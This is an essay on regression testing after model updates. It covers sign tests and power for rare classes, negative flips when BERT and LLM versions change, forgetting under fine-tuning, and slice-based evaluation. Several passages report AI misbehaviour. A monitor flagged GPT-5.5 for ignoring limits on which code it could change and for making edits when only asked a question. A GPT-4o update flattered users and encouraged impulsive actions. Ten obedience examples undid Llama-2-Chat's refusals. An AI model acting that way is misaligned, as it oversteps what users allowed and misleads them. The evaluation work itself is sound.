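Power is the probability that a test detects a loss of a given size when the loss is real. Power is low for a rare class even in the most favourable case, where the update breaks some of the class's queries and fixes none. With *k* losses, the p-value of the exact sign test is 0.5^*k*, so at least five losses are needed to get below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction over 61 classes lowers the threshold to 0.05/61, or about 0.00082. Eleven losses are then needed, because ten give a p-value of 0.00098 and eleven give 0.00049.

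The table below applies this to classes of different sizes, with results in percentage points. The last two columns give the true loss that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Test queries in class | Smallest loss that can pass, uncorrected | Smallest loss that can pass, Bonferroni | True loss detected 80% of the time, uncorrected | True loss detected 80% of the time, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
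| 10 | 50 | none | 58 | none |
| 20 | 25 | 55 | 31 | 62 |
| 50 | 10 | 22 | 13 | 26 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 7 |

A class with ten test queries can go from all right to all wrong without the drop being statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With 20 queries, more than ten must go from right to wrong for the drop to be significant. That is impossible if the old parser got only ten right, as may well happen with a rare class.

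If the update fixes even one query in the class, the number of losses needed for a p-value below 0.05 rises to seven, and the number needed to pass after Bonferroni correction rises to 14. The figures in the table are therefore a best case for this test.

Benjamini–Hochberg helps only when other classes have also got worse. At a false discovery rate of 10%, a class with eight losses and no gains is flagged if at least two other classes have p-values that small. A class with five losses and no gains is flagged only if at least 19 others have p-values as small as its own.

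Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations show the same pattern. When all 32 of the effects they tested were real, Bonferroni detected 42% of them on average and their method detected 65%. When they tested four effects and two were real, the figures were 62% and 70%. Their method helps least when an update damages only one or two rare classes.

For a class with 10 to 20 test queries, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that the class hasn't degraded. The test might detect a total failure, but it will usually miss a loss of 20 points. Lowering the threshold enough to catch smaller losses in these classes would fill the list with false alarms. No correction can solve this, because the test set doesn't contain enough information about these classes.

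### Getting more out of rare classes

The most reliable remedy is more test data for the rare classes. Detecting a 10-point loss 80% of the time after a Bonferroni correction takes about 135 queries in the favourable case where the update corrects no wrong answers. It takes more than 300 if the update turns 15% of the class's answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, as it did in class C. Class C had 200 queries, so the test had only about an even chance of detecting its loss.

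Random sampling is a slow way to find these queries. If a class appears in one request out of a thousand, the team would have to go through about 135,000 requests to collect 135 examples. The team can instead search the logs for likely examples or write new ones, as it does for a data patch, though written examples may differ from what users say. Adding these examples makes rare classes too common in the test set, so the team has to give examples of those classes less weight when it calculates overall exact match. Since the new queries all contain the class, the team can't use them to measure how often the parser produces it where it doesn't belong.

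Testing in two stages reduces the amount of labelling. First, the team runs an uncorrected test on the existing data to pick out suspicious classes. Then it collects fresh queries for those classes only, and corrects for that smaller number of tests. With six suspects, the threshold is 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and seven losses with no gains are enough to confirm that a class has degraded. Reusing the first set of queries would bias the second test, because the team chose those classes for doing badly on them. Classes with hardly any test queries won't show up as suspects in the first stage, so the team should add queries for the important ones regardless.

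The team can also leave out of the correction any class with too few flips to pass. A class with only six flips can't produce a p-value below 0.016, so it can't cause a false alarm at a much stricter threshold. If only 25 of the 61 classes have nine or more flips, the team can use 0.05/25 = 0.002 as its threshold. Nine losses with no gains would then pass, and so would class C. The team has to choose which classes to leave out based only on the total number of flips in each, without looking at how many were losses.

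Pooling related classes gives each test more queries. Suppose five rare intents have 20 test queries each and the update breaks three in each. Tested alone, each intent has a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence. Together they have 15 losses and no gains, with a p-value of 0.00003. However, the pooled test doesn't show which of the five got worse, and a gain in one can cancel a loss in another, just as in overall exact match. Each group should therefore reflect the structure of the task, for example by containing all the intents that look up a place. A query that contains several of the pooled classes should count only once.

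A hierarchical model is a compromise between testing each class alone and pooling them all. It assumes that the true changes in the classes vary around a common average, and moves each observed change towards that average. In its simplest form,

estimated change = average + *w* × (observed change − average)

*w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the observed change, and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across classes, which the model estimates from all the classes together. Noisy changes are pulled most strongly toward the average. If the average change is zero and τ is 5 points, a class that loses three of its 20 queries has an observed loss of 15 points but an estimated loss of about 4. Class C's loss shrinks only from 10 points to about 7 because its score is more precise, so C now ranks above the smaller class.

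The drawback of a hierarchical estimate is that it also makes a rare class that did collapse look better than it is. Using a separate average for classes missing from the patch can reduce this problem, since those classes may be more likely to lose accuracy. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that Bayesian models may estimate scores for small groups more accurately, but don't allow the same kind of statistical analysis as a confidence interval. A hierarchical estimate is most useful for deciding which classes to examine first. For a class with ten test queries, someone can also read all ten outputs from both models.

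## Do updates of language models show the same hidden losses?

A developer can update a language model by fine-tuning it or by replacing it with a separately trained version. Both can make some previously correct answers wrong while the overall score rises. Replacement does this to many answers because separately trained models make different mistakes. Fine-tuning as developers commonly do it causes less forgetting than continual-learning experiments suggest. The evidence that losses concentrate in particular subjects or skills is weaker than the evidence that individual answers change.

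### Retrained classifiers

Researchers first measured these losses in image classifiers, where retraining can turn some correct predictions into errors even when accuracy barely changes. When Yan and colleagues retrained a small network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet, predictions for 6.4% of the test images went from right to wrong. In another experiment, they trained the new network on twice as many images per class as the old one. Its error rate was 4.9 points lower, but predictions for 4.0% of the images still went from right to wrong.

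Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same problem in language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT-base on tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, then fine-tuned a fresh copy with a different random seed. This counts as replacement because the second model doesn't start from the first one's fine-tuned weights. Changing only the seed produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of the inputs in the four tasks in their main table. (Their text gives the maximum as 3.56%, but the table lists 4.17% for MRPC, a paraphrase task.) On RTE, a task with only about 300 test inputs, the rate was 11.4%.

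The seed experiment also gives a baseline for larger changes. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, replacing BERT-base with the larger BERT-large raised accuracy by 0.35 points but turned 2.8% of the answers from right to wrong, eight times the gain. Changing only the seed did the same to 2.3% of the answers, so the larger model added only about half a point to the losses from retraining alone.

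Both groups tried two remedies, distillation and ensembles. Distillation trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs as well as to give the right answers. Yan and colleagues used a version that puts six times as much weight on imitating the old model where it was right than where it was wrong, so that the new model is less likely to copy its mistakes. An ensemble combines several models trained with different seeds. The table gives the share of test inputs that went from right to wrong.

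| Update | No remedy | Distillation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 retrained on ImageNet | 6.4% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| BERT-base with a new seed, average of seven tasks | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| BERT-base to BERT-large, average of seven tasks | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The ensemble figures aren't directly comparable, because Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and the new network with ensembles of 16, while Xie and colleagues kept a single old model and used a vote of five new ones. Running 16 networks for every request is too expensive for most products.

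Xie and colleagues found a way to get much of the benefit while serving only one model, though it requires extra training runs. They fine-tuned 20 BERT-base models on MRPC and chose the one that produced the fewest negative flips, on average, when it replaced each of the others. Its negative flip rate on a separate half of the test data was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for a typical single model and 3.1% for an ensemble. They attribute this to each seed leading a model to rely on somewhat different patterns in the data, so that a model near the middle of the group has fewer unusual failures.

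They also generated 500 test cases for each of several narrow language skills. The old BERT-base got every case right in the synonym test. Five BERT-large models, fine-tuned with different seeds, got 77% of those cases wrong on average. In a test that rewrote active sentences as passive ones, 95.5% of cases went from right to wrong. BERT-large was still slightly more accurate than BERT-base on the ordinary paraphrase test sets, so the usual accuracy score hid these losses.

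These percentages call for some caution. The cases in each test come from a few templates, and a model tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test together, so 500 cases give much less information than 500 independent requests. The comparison also starts from a single BERT-base model that happened to pass, and a model trained with another seed might have failed the same test before the update.

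### New versions of language models

Cacioli compared two pairs of small language models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. There were 500 questions each on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, for a total of 80,000 answers. Cacioli could therefore compare a model's probability of being right before and after an update, instead of a single right or wrong answer.

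To decide which questions had really changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than the error of the test. For each question,

index = (*p*_new − *p*_old) / *S*_diff

Here *p* is the share of the ten answers that were right, and *S*_diff estimates how much the difference would vary if neither model had changed:

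*S*_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

SD is the standard deviation of *p* across all the questions. The reliability, *r*, measures how closely the scores from one random half of the ten answers match those from the other half. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the Llama pair, *S*_diff was 0.085, so *p* had to change by more than 0.167, or at least two answers out of ten. For the Qwen pair, *S*_diff was 0.055, which also required a change of at least two answers.

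| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | physics | law |

Results on most questions didn't change, partly because many questions were too easy or too hard for both models in a pair. On about half of the Llama questions and two-thirds of the Qwen questions, either both models gave ten right answers or neither gave any.

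A serious weakness of the index is that it uses one *S*_diff for every question, even though answers vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. On such a question, even if there were no real change between the two models, their scores would differ by two or more answers out of ten about half the time, which would count as a reliable change. Cacioli acknowledges that the method ignores this difference between questions, but also reports that calculating *S*_diff separately by difficulty flagged more changes than using a single value.

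The size of the changes is better evidence that many of them are real. Among Llama's flagged questions, the median shift was five answers out of ten, so at least 210 questions shifted by five or more. If the model had not changed, chance would produce a shift that large on at most 4% of questions, or about 80 out of 2,000. For Qwen, the median shift was nine out of ten, which chance would almost never produce.

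Cacioli also ran a permutation check, which swaps the labels of the old and new models at random 1,000 times. For Qwen, 306 questions improved, slightly more than the cut-off of 299, but the 254 that got worse did not pass. The check probably doesn't test whether the gains or losses were noise. Tossing a coin for each of the 560 changed questions to decide whether it counts as better or worse gives the same cut-off of 299. Because swapping labels never alters the total number of changes, the check can show only whether gains outnumber losses, and the two counts could not both have passed.

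For Llama, both counts did pass the cut-off of 229, with 321 questions better and 270 worse, which should be impossible for the same reason. The paper gives two totals for Llama's changed questions, 591 and 426, and the cut-off fits the smaller one. The matching counts are 220 better and 206 worse, and neither exceeds 229. The check therefore doesn't show whether Llama's losses were real, and the flagged gains and losses are close enough in number that chance could explain the split.

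The losses in single subjects are less certain than the changes in single questions. Llama had 0.66 reliable improvements for every reliable deterioration in physics, and Qwen had 0.80 in law. If the changed questions were spread evenly over the four subjects, the imbalance would be a little over two standard errors for Llama in physics and about 1.3 for Qwen in law. Each was the model's worst subject of the four, so a correction for multiple tests would leave the physics loss borderline and the law loss well short of significance. Cacioli's own tests show that the pattern of change differed between subjects for both pairs, which is a weaker claim than a loss in any one subject.

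Scores tended to fall on easy questions and rise on hard ones. Among the analysed questions that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten tries, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. Scores near either extreme have little room to move except towards the middle, so almost any comparison would show this regression. Cacioli argues that regression can't explain the losses in physics and law, because it should affect every subject alike. But that holds only if the subjects start at similar levels, since a subject in which the old model did unusually well has more questions that can get worse.

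Scoring one answer per question missed many of the changes. Cacioli compared the index for the Llama pair with a single run in which each model gave its most probable answer. Of the 425 questions with a reliable change, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single run. For example, if a model's accuracy on a question falls from 90% to 60%, the right answer may still be its most probable one. Users would then see four times as many wrong answers, but a single-answer test would show none. Some of the 179 are probably false alarms from the index, so the true share of missed changes may be lower.

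### Predicting which answers will break

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026) looked for a signal that predicts which inputs an update is likely to break, so that a team could check those first. It studied six updates of open models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose in all six updates, by 4 to 29 points. But in the five updates between models of comparable strength, the new model failed at least 8% of the problems that the old model had solved on HumanEval, a small programming test.

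On multiple-choice questions, updates tend to break the answers the old model was least sure of. The study scores each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer above one that survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In those five updates, the old model's low confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only between 0.44 and 0.64 on the coding problems in HumanEval.

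The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For programs and harder mathematics, adding a signal that compares the two models often helped. One such signal, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The differences on HumanEval are uncertain because each update broke only 10 to 17 answers there.

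These results assume that the team already knows which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the score of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, probably because low confidence signals an error but not whether the old model made the same one. The scores of some comparisons between the models fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the score of likelihood drift on HumanEval fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. A team could use such signals to choose extra cases for labelling or to send risky requests back to the old model, but these signals can't replace a test of the classes the team cares about.

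### Fine-tuning one language model

A new version of a model may differ from the old one in design, data and training, so comparing versions can't show how much damage an ordinary round of fine-tuning does. Harmon and colleagues studied nearly 30 combinations of a language model and further training, and compared each model before and after that training. They used 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subtopics, and sorted the subtopics into nine groups such as mathematics, logic and culture.

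Their correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions starts from the share of negative flips that guessing alone would produce. For questions with *k* options, where *a* is the share of right answers,

flips by chance = (1 − *a*_old)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*_new)

corrected forgetting = negative flip rate − flips by chance

with zero as the minimum. The first factor estimates the old model's lucky guesses. If it gets 20% of four-option questions wrong, and one guess in four is right, then it also guessed about 6.7% right. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right, so that 10% of the answers are negative flips. Chance then accounts for 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%, and corrected forgetting is 8%. The paper works through the same case and gives about 6%, which doesn't match its formula.

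The correction is probably too small. A model could score 80% on four-option questions by reliably getting 73.3% right and guessing at random on the rest. If it answered the same questions again with no training in between, about 5% would go from right to wrong, because it would miss three-quarters of the questions it had first guessed correctly. The formula would subtract only 1.3 points, since it applies the model's overall error rate of 20% to questions on which the model is only guessing. The other 3.7 points would count as forgetting. The models' answers were also generated with some random sampling, which can change them even on questions where the models aren't guessing. Running the old model twice would give a baseline for both effects.

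Even with this upward bias, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting:

| Further training | Forgetting | Answers that went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | low to moderate | few |
| Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests | low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge | a moderate number, mostly in mathematics |
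| Reasoning training from a base model | mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | many, mostly in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | low | few |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | mixed | mixed |

Much of the literature on continual learning reports severe forgetting in language models, perhaps because experiments on forgetting often train a model on one narrow task after another, while developers usually mix many kinds of examples. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on a narrower set of data, showed consistently high forgetting. Fine-tuning a model on one data patch may be closer to that case than to a developer's general training. However, the models trained on only a small amount of reasoning data forgot very little. Larger models also tended to forget less than smaller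 ones.

The peak in the culture group is weaker evidence of a concentrated loss than it seems, because the group has only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks that showed similar trends in forgetting and improvement, which makes the groups look more different than if they had been fixed in advance.

In their comparison of Qwen2.5 with its coding version, Qwen2.5-Coder, the ordinary drop in accuracy suggests little forgetting, but counting negative flips reveals a moderate amount. Part of this gap must be churn that the correction didn't remove. Averaging the weights of the old and updated models, a proposed remedy, didn't reliably reduce forgetting. For one model, OpenThinker3, mixing in even a small share of the old weights made performance much worse.

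### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Several recent experiments have found less forgetting with reinforcement, and Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, offer one explanation. They distinguish an answer's content from its style. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but the person who wrote the examples may prefer one. Supervised training teaches the model that preference along with the answer, while reinforcement rewards all three equally.

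Liang and colleagues analyse a simple classifier with two possible answers, each of which it can express in several styles. The classifier gives every expression a score and outputs the one with the highest score:

score of an expression = score of its answer + score of its style

Suppose the training examples strongly favour one wording of the first answer but use several wordings of the second about equally. Training raises the style score of the favoured wording. On some inputs from an earlier task where the second answer is right, the favoured wording can now score higher than every wording of the second answer. The learned preference for one wording then causes forgetting, even though every training example was correct.

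They prove that, under idealised conditions, supervised training causes such errors for a time, while reinforcement causes none. The errors disappear if supervised training continues long enough with small steps. In simulations of eight tasks with limited data, reinforcement also caused some forgetting, but less than supervised training at every learning rate they tried. When the examples showed no preference in style, the gap between the two methods disappeared under the idealised conditions, as the theory predicts.

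None of this involves an actual language model, and it may matter less for a parser, because each request normally has only one correct output. Harmon and colleagues also found that supervised and reinforcement training led to similar amounts of forgetting, so they didn't separate the two in their results. But their models differed in many other ways, which could have hidden a difference between the two methods. Reinforcement training may not protect a team's rare classes, but varying the wording of the training examples takes little effort.

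### Lost knowledge or lost access

Fine-tuning can hide knowledge without erasing it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "spurious forgetting". In one example, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a standard test, but refused none after training on ten examples that taught it to be completely obedient. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. So few examples are unlikely to have erased the results of extensive safety training and then taught them again.

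For a more controlled test, Zheng and colleagues invented biographies of 100,000 people and trained a small model on them, first as plain statements and then as questions and answers. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. To find out whether the model still had the facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got about 96% of them right, even at the end of the new training. The retraining had not included the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them.

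Their best remedy was to freeze the lowest layers during the new training, which raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. No other method that avoided stored data exceeded 22%. Freezing made Lialin and colleagues' parsers worse, but those had to learn new features for a weak class.

Palit and colleagues explain why such a collapse can affect some facts and not others. They taught a small model two sets of invented facts, A and B, whose answers, such as the names of cities, came from separate halves of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on new facts whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of B stayed mostly intact, but recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. When recall of A was at its lowest, an average over both sets would have shown only about half of A's loss.

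The cause lies in what the questions have in common, such as the phrase "The hometown of … is". In a simplified version of the model, the internal representation *h* of every old fact changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = −α × (average error gradient of the new facts)

where α measures how much structure the questions share. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all of them move together towards the answers in the new data. The model then picks those answers too often, but the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the information survives. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this common shift gets in the way and training partly reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up in the meantime, and those cause the slow, lasting decline.

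OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, showed a similar loss. Its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts concerned invented people, but never recovered by itself when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. If parsers behave the same way, a patch full of routes and destinations would push the model towards those labels and away from classes missing from the patch. The damage would also depend on when training stopped, so two checkpoints from the same run could lead a team to opposite conclusions about a rare class.

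Some forgetting is a real loss, though. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models and then fine-tuned them on Spanish text. A model trained on about 20 words or word pieces per weight could learn more Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 per weight had almost no spare capacity and could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Small models that developers train for a long time to keep running costs low may be closer to this limit than large ones.

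Marek and colleagues found that a model's own generated text can help prevent forgetting when the model has spare capacity. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generate text from only the marker that opens a document, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text while fine-tuning it on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. This almost eliminated forgetting and required none of the original training data. But they measured forgetting as average accuracy over three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, which could hide a loss in one topic. Text that the model generates at random will also contain few examples of rare topics, so the method may protect them least.

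A test can count a correct answer as forgotten if the model gives it in the wrong format. Harmon and colleagues found that a coding model asked who was president of the United States might put the answer inside a block of code, where the scoring program couldn't always detect it. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format removed much of the apparent forgetting. A person could still find the president's name in the code, so the test would exaggerate the harm. For a voice assistant, though, the failure is real, because a phone that needs a function call can't act on an answer in the wrong format.

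## What should be tested when outputs have no fixed classes?

The labels in a parser's output supply the classes to test. A chatbot's answer has no such labels, whether the user wants a refund or asks if two medicines are safe together, so the team has to choose its own slices, or groups of inputs to score separately.

### Why single answers and overall scores both fall short

Suppose a team tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions, 50 of them about medicines, before and after an update. The update breaks 15 of the medicine answers and fixes 5, so accuracy on those questions falls by 20 percentage points. On the other 950 questions, it breaks 95 answers and fixes 95.

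The overall score falls by one point. Even if the update had made no difference, 210 flips would produce a fall that large about a quarter of the time. Reading the broken answers one by one doesn't help much, because there are 110 of them and 95 are ordinary churn. Within the medicine slice, though, at least 15 losses in 20 flips would happen by chance only about once in 50 tries. (A team that tests many slices still has to correct for their number.)

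Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue for slices as the unit of regression testing (rerunning tests after a change to check that nothing has broken). They address developers who build on another company's language model and can't control when it changes. They tested five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on detecting toxic comments, using four prompts and two datasets, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations of model pair, prompt and dataset. In 29 of the other 33, the newer model still got at least one answer wrong that the older one had got right.

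In ordinary software, one failing test indicates a bug. By that standard nearly all of these updates would fail, since about 11% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Ma and colleagues propose that a test should fail only when the score on a slice changes by more than a set threshold.

One update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on 1,000 general internet comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for software projects. Pooling the two datasets would have shown a gain of about 7.6 points and hidden the decline on GitHub discussions.

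Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub dataset but 90% of the broken answers. Politics triggered 25.7% of all toxic discussions and 33.3% of those with broken answers. For toxicity aimed at code, the figures were 21.6% and 33.3%. These percentages would fit as few as ten broken answers, nine of them on toxic discussions, with three of the nine triggered by politics and three aimed at code. Nine out of ten would still be unlikely by chance, but three out of nine is only about one more than expected for each category.

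### Where slices come from

Ma and colleagues could do this because the dataset came with notes on each toxic discussion. Metadata such as language, customer type or topic is the easiest source of slices, but *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that it works only if somebody has recorded the right categories.

A team can also write tests for particular skills, such as handling negation. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, organises tests this way. The team writes templates and fills them with different words, which produces hundreds of cases with known answers. Some tests don't need a known answer, as long as the team knows how a change to the input should affect the output. For example, swapping one city for another in a hotel review shouldn't change whether a classifier labels the review positive. The synonym test that BERT-large failed in Xie and colleagues' experiments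 is a slice of this kind.

For safety, developers often define slices by type of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses to difficult prompts that complied with the company's rules in each of nine categories. GPT-5.5 scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in six of them. Between the two models, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.925 on extremism and from 0.943 to 0.868 on hate, but rose from 0.790 to 0.822 on harassment. The average over the nine categories fell by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 7.5 each for extremism and hate.

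OpenAI describes the two models as on par and most of the falls as not statistically significant. The table doesn't list how many prompts each category had, so this is hard to check. If extremism had 40 prompts, the fall would be three answers, with a p-value of 0.125 on the sign test. With 120 prompts, it would be nine answers, with a p-value of 0.002.

The drop in the hate score was a scoring problem. OpenAI traced it to requests to translate disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. A low score on a slice can come from the grader or the model, so evaluators should read the outputs before trying to fix the model.

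Scores often fall in single categories, but not always. OpenAI reported "light regressions" for GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant but better than the August version, so whether it showed a regression depended on which version OpenAI compared it with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on par with or better than the previous model's across the safety evaluations, except for a fall on hateful image requests that was not significant.

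### Automatic discovery

Someone has to think of all these slices in advance. Slice discovery methods instead search for coherent groups of inputs that a model tends to get wrong. Some try combinations of recorded properties, such as long questions with few names. Others convert each input into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for clusters of errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a person who confirms whether examples belong to a suspected slice, and tests the approach on toxicity classification. *BehaviorBox* looks for slices on which two language models differ, which is closer to what a team needs when it compares an old model with an updated one.

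OpenAI did something similar by hand for GPT-5.5. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking continue the same internal coding sessions, and an automated monitor flagged bad behaviour. GPT-5.5 got slightly more flags in several categories, nearly all of low severity. To find out why, OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and what the model did wrong. Flags increased significantly in some groups, where GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Each of these groups could become a slice for testing the next update.

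### Slices from an agent's logs

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, automate both the search for slices and the choice of which to test first. Their test case is an agent that repairs code. It receives a description of a software problem, explores the code, edits it and submits a fix, which succeeds if it passes all the tests for that problem. The test set is SWE-bench Verified, with 500 problems from 12 Python projects. The method works as follows:

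1. Run the old version on every problem and save the logs. Label each step of a log by what the agent was doing, such as exploring, editing or testing.
2. Compute ten numbers from each log. These include the share of steps spent on testing, how much the edits concentrated on one file, and how closely the agent followed the plan in its instructions.
3. Divide the problems into slices with an evolutionary search, which starts from random groupings and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. A good slice contains problems with similar logs that the old version either mostly solved or mostly failed.
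4. Train a model to predict success from the ten numbers, using the old version's results.
5. Run the updated version on one to four problems from each slice.
6. Classify each slice as worse, better or unchanged. The classifier uses the change in failures on the sampled problems and the share of the slice that they represent.
7. Rank the slices classified as worse first, then the better ones, then the unchanged ones. Within each group, put the slices with the largest changes in predicted success at the top.

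Muse and colleagues tested two changes of model and two changes to the agent's prompt. They scored each ranking by the area under a curve that plots the share of worsened slices found against the share of slices inspected. The area is larger when the worsened slices come early in the ranking. The last column gives the range, across the four sample sizes, of the increase in area over a random order.

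| Change | Problems solved | Slices that got worse | Gain over random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 8–37% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 14–46% |
| First prompt change | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 34–49% |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 27–44% |

In three of the four cases, the agent solved more problems overall while some slices got worse.

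The gains over random order are harder to interpret. Muse and colleagues balanced the data so that half the slices in each test had got worse. With that balance, a perfect order would score about 0.75 over the whole curve and a random one about 0.5. CASPER's best score was about 0.6 for each change, but the random orders scored only 0.40 to 0.45. If the calculation leaves out part of the curve, the comparison may still be fair. If the random orders were unusually poor, the real gains are smaller. In that case, CASPER's scores of 0.48 and 0.47 on the two model changes, with one problem per slice, would be no better than chance.

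Random order is also an easy baseline to beat, because it doesn't use the updated version. With 52 slices, CASPER runs that version on 52 of the 500 problems at the smallest sample size and on 208 at the largest. A more useful baseline would rank the slices by how many more of the sampled problems fail after the change. The published gains also come from the best of 12 variants for each change, chosen on the same data. On the Claude update, with three problems per slice, the worst variant scored 0.37, below the random order's 0.41.

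### The cost of searching and testing on the same data

CASPER forms its slices from the old version's successes and failures, and the evaluation then counts losses on the same problems, so some losses are likely even without a real change. If the old version solved every problem in a slice, the slice's score can only stay the same or fall. Muse and colleagues count any rise in failures as a regression, so one lucky success that doesn't repeat is enough to make such a slice count as one. They set the model's temperature to zero to reduce random variation, but Ma and colleagues note that some can remain. As with classes, running the old version twice would give a baseline for losses that occur by chance.

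Any search for the worst slice has a similar problem. Suppose a team checks 100 slices of 50 inputs each, and in every slice the update breaks 10% of the answers on average and fixes another 10%. The standard error of each slice's change is √(0.2/50) ≈ 6.3 points, so the worst of the 100 will typically appear to have lost about 16 points, even though its expected loss on fresh inputs is zero.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured this effect with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its method, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test inputs into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it compares the error rates of discovery inputs with and without that property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels many times to see how large a gap chance can produce. If a property's gap exceeds that level,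 JANUS checks it on the holdout set, where the gap must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

In one analysis of questions about long documents, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one passed the shuffling test, and its gap fell from 36 points to 5 in the holdout set. A larger gap shrank less in an experiment with invented tables of staff and projects. Questions that needed three lookups instead of one had an error rate 67 points higher in the discovery set and 48 points higher in the holdout set.

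Splitting the data makes differences harder to detect in each half. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of 115 to 160 inputs in which one property really raised the error rate. They confirmed a 10-point difference less than 4% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for them to confirm it 80% of the time.

A team comparing two models can search for slices in half of its test inputs and measure the losses in the other half. Slices that the team chose before seeing any results don't need this split, so it helps to define the important ones early.

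Choosing individual test inputs by their results can also bias a comparison. OpenAI built the prompts for its harm categories around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of the model on such prompts. The score for threatening harassment rose from 0.653 to 0.706, but part of that gain could be regression to the mean if the August model's failures helped decide which prompts were included. The score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925 despite any advantage this selection gave the October model, but a change that small could be a single answer out of 120.

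### A behaviour with no slice

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

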